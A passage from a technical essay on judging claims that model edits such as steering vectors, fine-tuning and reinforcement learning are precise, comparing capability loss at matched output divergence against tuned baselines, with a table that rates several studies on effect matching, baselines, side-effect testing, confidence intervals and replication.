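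The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would be two edits that have the same effect and the same divergence on the target requests but do different amounts of damage elsewhere. Conditional steering and null-space constraints are natural candidates because they are designed to change only the answers to harmful requests. In Canesse and colleagues' tests on Gemma, adaptive steering reduced MMLU accuracy far less than unconditional steering did at almost the same refusal rate, and NSPO made models much safer with little capability loss. None of these experiments measured divergence on the harmful requests, so their results are only suggestive.

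They do give a reason to doubt that Shenfeld and colleagues' curve, fitted to ordinary training, applies to edits with built-in protection. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion theoretically. It bounds forgetting by the divergence on the old task's data, and argues that restricting divergence on the new task protects old abilities only if the two tasks' data are similar enough. The hypothesis is safer but less informative when divergence is measured on the old task, because a model whose answers to mathematics problems haven't changed must have the same mathematics score.

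Matching divergence doesn't match effect. For a small steering vector v at strength c, the divergence is approximately

½c² vᵀFv,

where F measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. Two vectors of the same length can therefore disturb the model by very different amounts. If vᵀFv is 0.02 for one and 0.32 for the other, the latter reaches the same divergence at a quarter of the strength. For this reason *SteerCheck* (2026) compares steering directions at a fixed divergence on neutral prompts instead of a fixed length.

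Some edits have a larger effect than others at the same divergence. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested six combinations of model and concept at several levels of divergence on neutral sentences, and the usual difference of means was the most effective direction only once. In a toy navigation task, *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) found that fine-tuning changed an agent's route more than any of the compact methods at the same divergence. So even if capability loss depends only on divergence, the choice of technique can determine how large an effect an edit has for a given loss.

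### The simple alternatives

A careful method has to beat well-tuned versions of cruder methods as well as other alternatives. The simplest alternative is a different system prompt, which often does well. Kurzeja and a coauthor trained steering vectors that raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10% in early versions of Gemini 1.5 while mostly preserving other abilities. On the next version, stronger prompts did at least as well, and the researchers ended the project.

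Prompts can also have side effects, and Llama 2's safety instructions and Anthropic's prompt for political even-handedness both had them. Yang and colleagues' fixed template increased expression of the concept by 0.77, compared with 0.96 for a prompt tailored to the concept, and reduced relevance almost three times as much. A fair baseline therefore needs as much work on the prompt as on the edit.

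Mixing general data into the training is another option. In the results for BFPO and for Mou and colleagues' mixed-data training, this limited the capability loss but weakened the safety gain, so it is still unclear how much capability is lost at the same level of safety.

The training answers may matter more than what the editor adds to them. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, which they attributed to training on answers written by the current model. Supervised fine-tuning gained much of the same benefit when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Answers written only by the original model were not enough, so an editor who generates one set of answers before training,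 as Microsoft did for its version of DeepSeek-R1, may get less protection.

In the same experiments, reinforcement learning had a similar balance of gains and losses with or without a KL penalty, except when training Llama models to follow instructions. This fits the divergence hypothesis, since reinforcement learning already stays close to the original model without the penalty. The penalty can be essential for other kinds of training, as in the experiments that used it to keep bad medical advice from spreading to other subjects.

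The last alternative is a weaker version of the crude edit, with less training or a lower strength. Authors leave out this comparison more often than any other. In *Retaining by Doing*, a tenfold lower learning rate reduced forgetting under supervised fine-tuning, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data. Weaker supervised fine-tuning therefore couldn't match reinforcement learning in that study. The result covers only one kind of training, and anyone who claims that an edit is precise should run the same check.

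### Judging a claim of precision

The questions in the table below apply to any such claim. Matching the effect and tuning the baselines equally make the comparison fair. Testing abilities that the technique wasn't designed to protect shows whether the damage has only moved elsewhere. These tests should include behaviours close to the target. Goyal and Daumé found in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that evaluators rarely check such behaviours, even though they may be the most likely to change. Confidence intervals matter because many of the losses are only a few points.

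Bhandari and Wade compared the capability loss from steering three models in 8-bit and uncompressed form, at the same change in sentiment. Pooled across models, the estimated difference in loss was 1 point on GSM8K, with a 90% interval from −2.6 to +0.7 points, within their equivalence margin of 3 points. For 4-bit models, the interval from −6.7 to +3.3 points extended beyond that margin, so they drew no conclusion.

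| Study | Effect matched? | Baselines tuned equally? | Unprotected abilities tested? | Intervals given? | Repeated by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | No, best overall score | Mostly, but only steering had an adjustable strength | No, only relevance and fluency | Not for the average scores | Partly: prompting still led, but features did better |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, by curves across strengths | Mostly, using each method's usual strengths | Yes, eleven side effects | Not in the main comparison | Not yet |
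| Chen and Arditi | Yes, same hallucination score | Yes, a range of strengths for both | Only MMLU | No | Partly: MMLU held, but refusals changed |
| Tang and colleagues | No, trait scores didn't overlap | Same layers and strengths | Yes, MMLU and three safety tests | No | Not yet |
| Siu and colleagues | No, ratio of effect to side effect | Yes, same search for each method | Yes, across 18 datasets | Significance tests | Not yet |
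| Shenfeld and colleagues | Yes, same accuracy on the new task | Yes, dozens of settings for each | Yes, six benchmarks | Only for the small network | Partly: less forgetting, but not the KL curve |
| Bhandari and Wade | Yes, same change in sentiment | Yes, same technique throughout | Only GSM8K and MMLU | Yes | Not yet |
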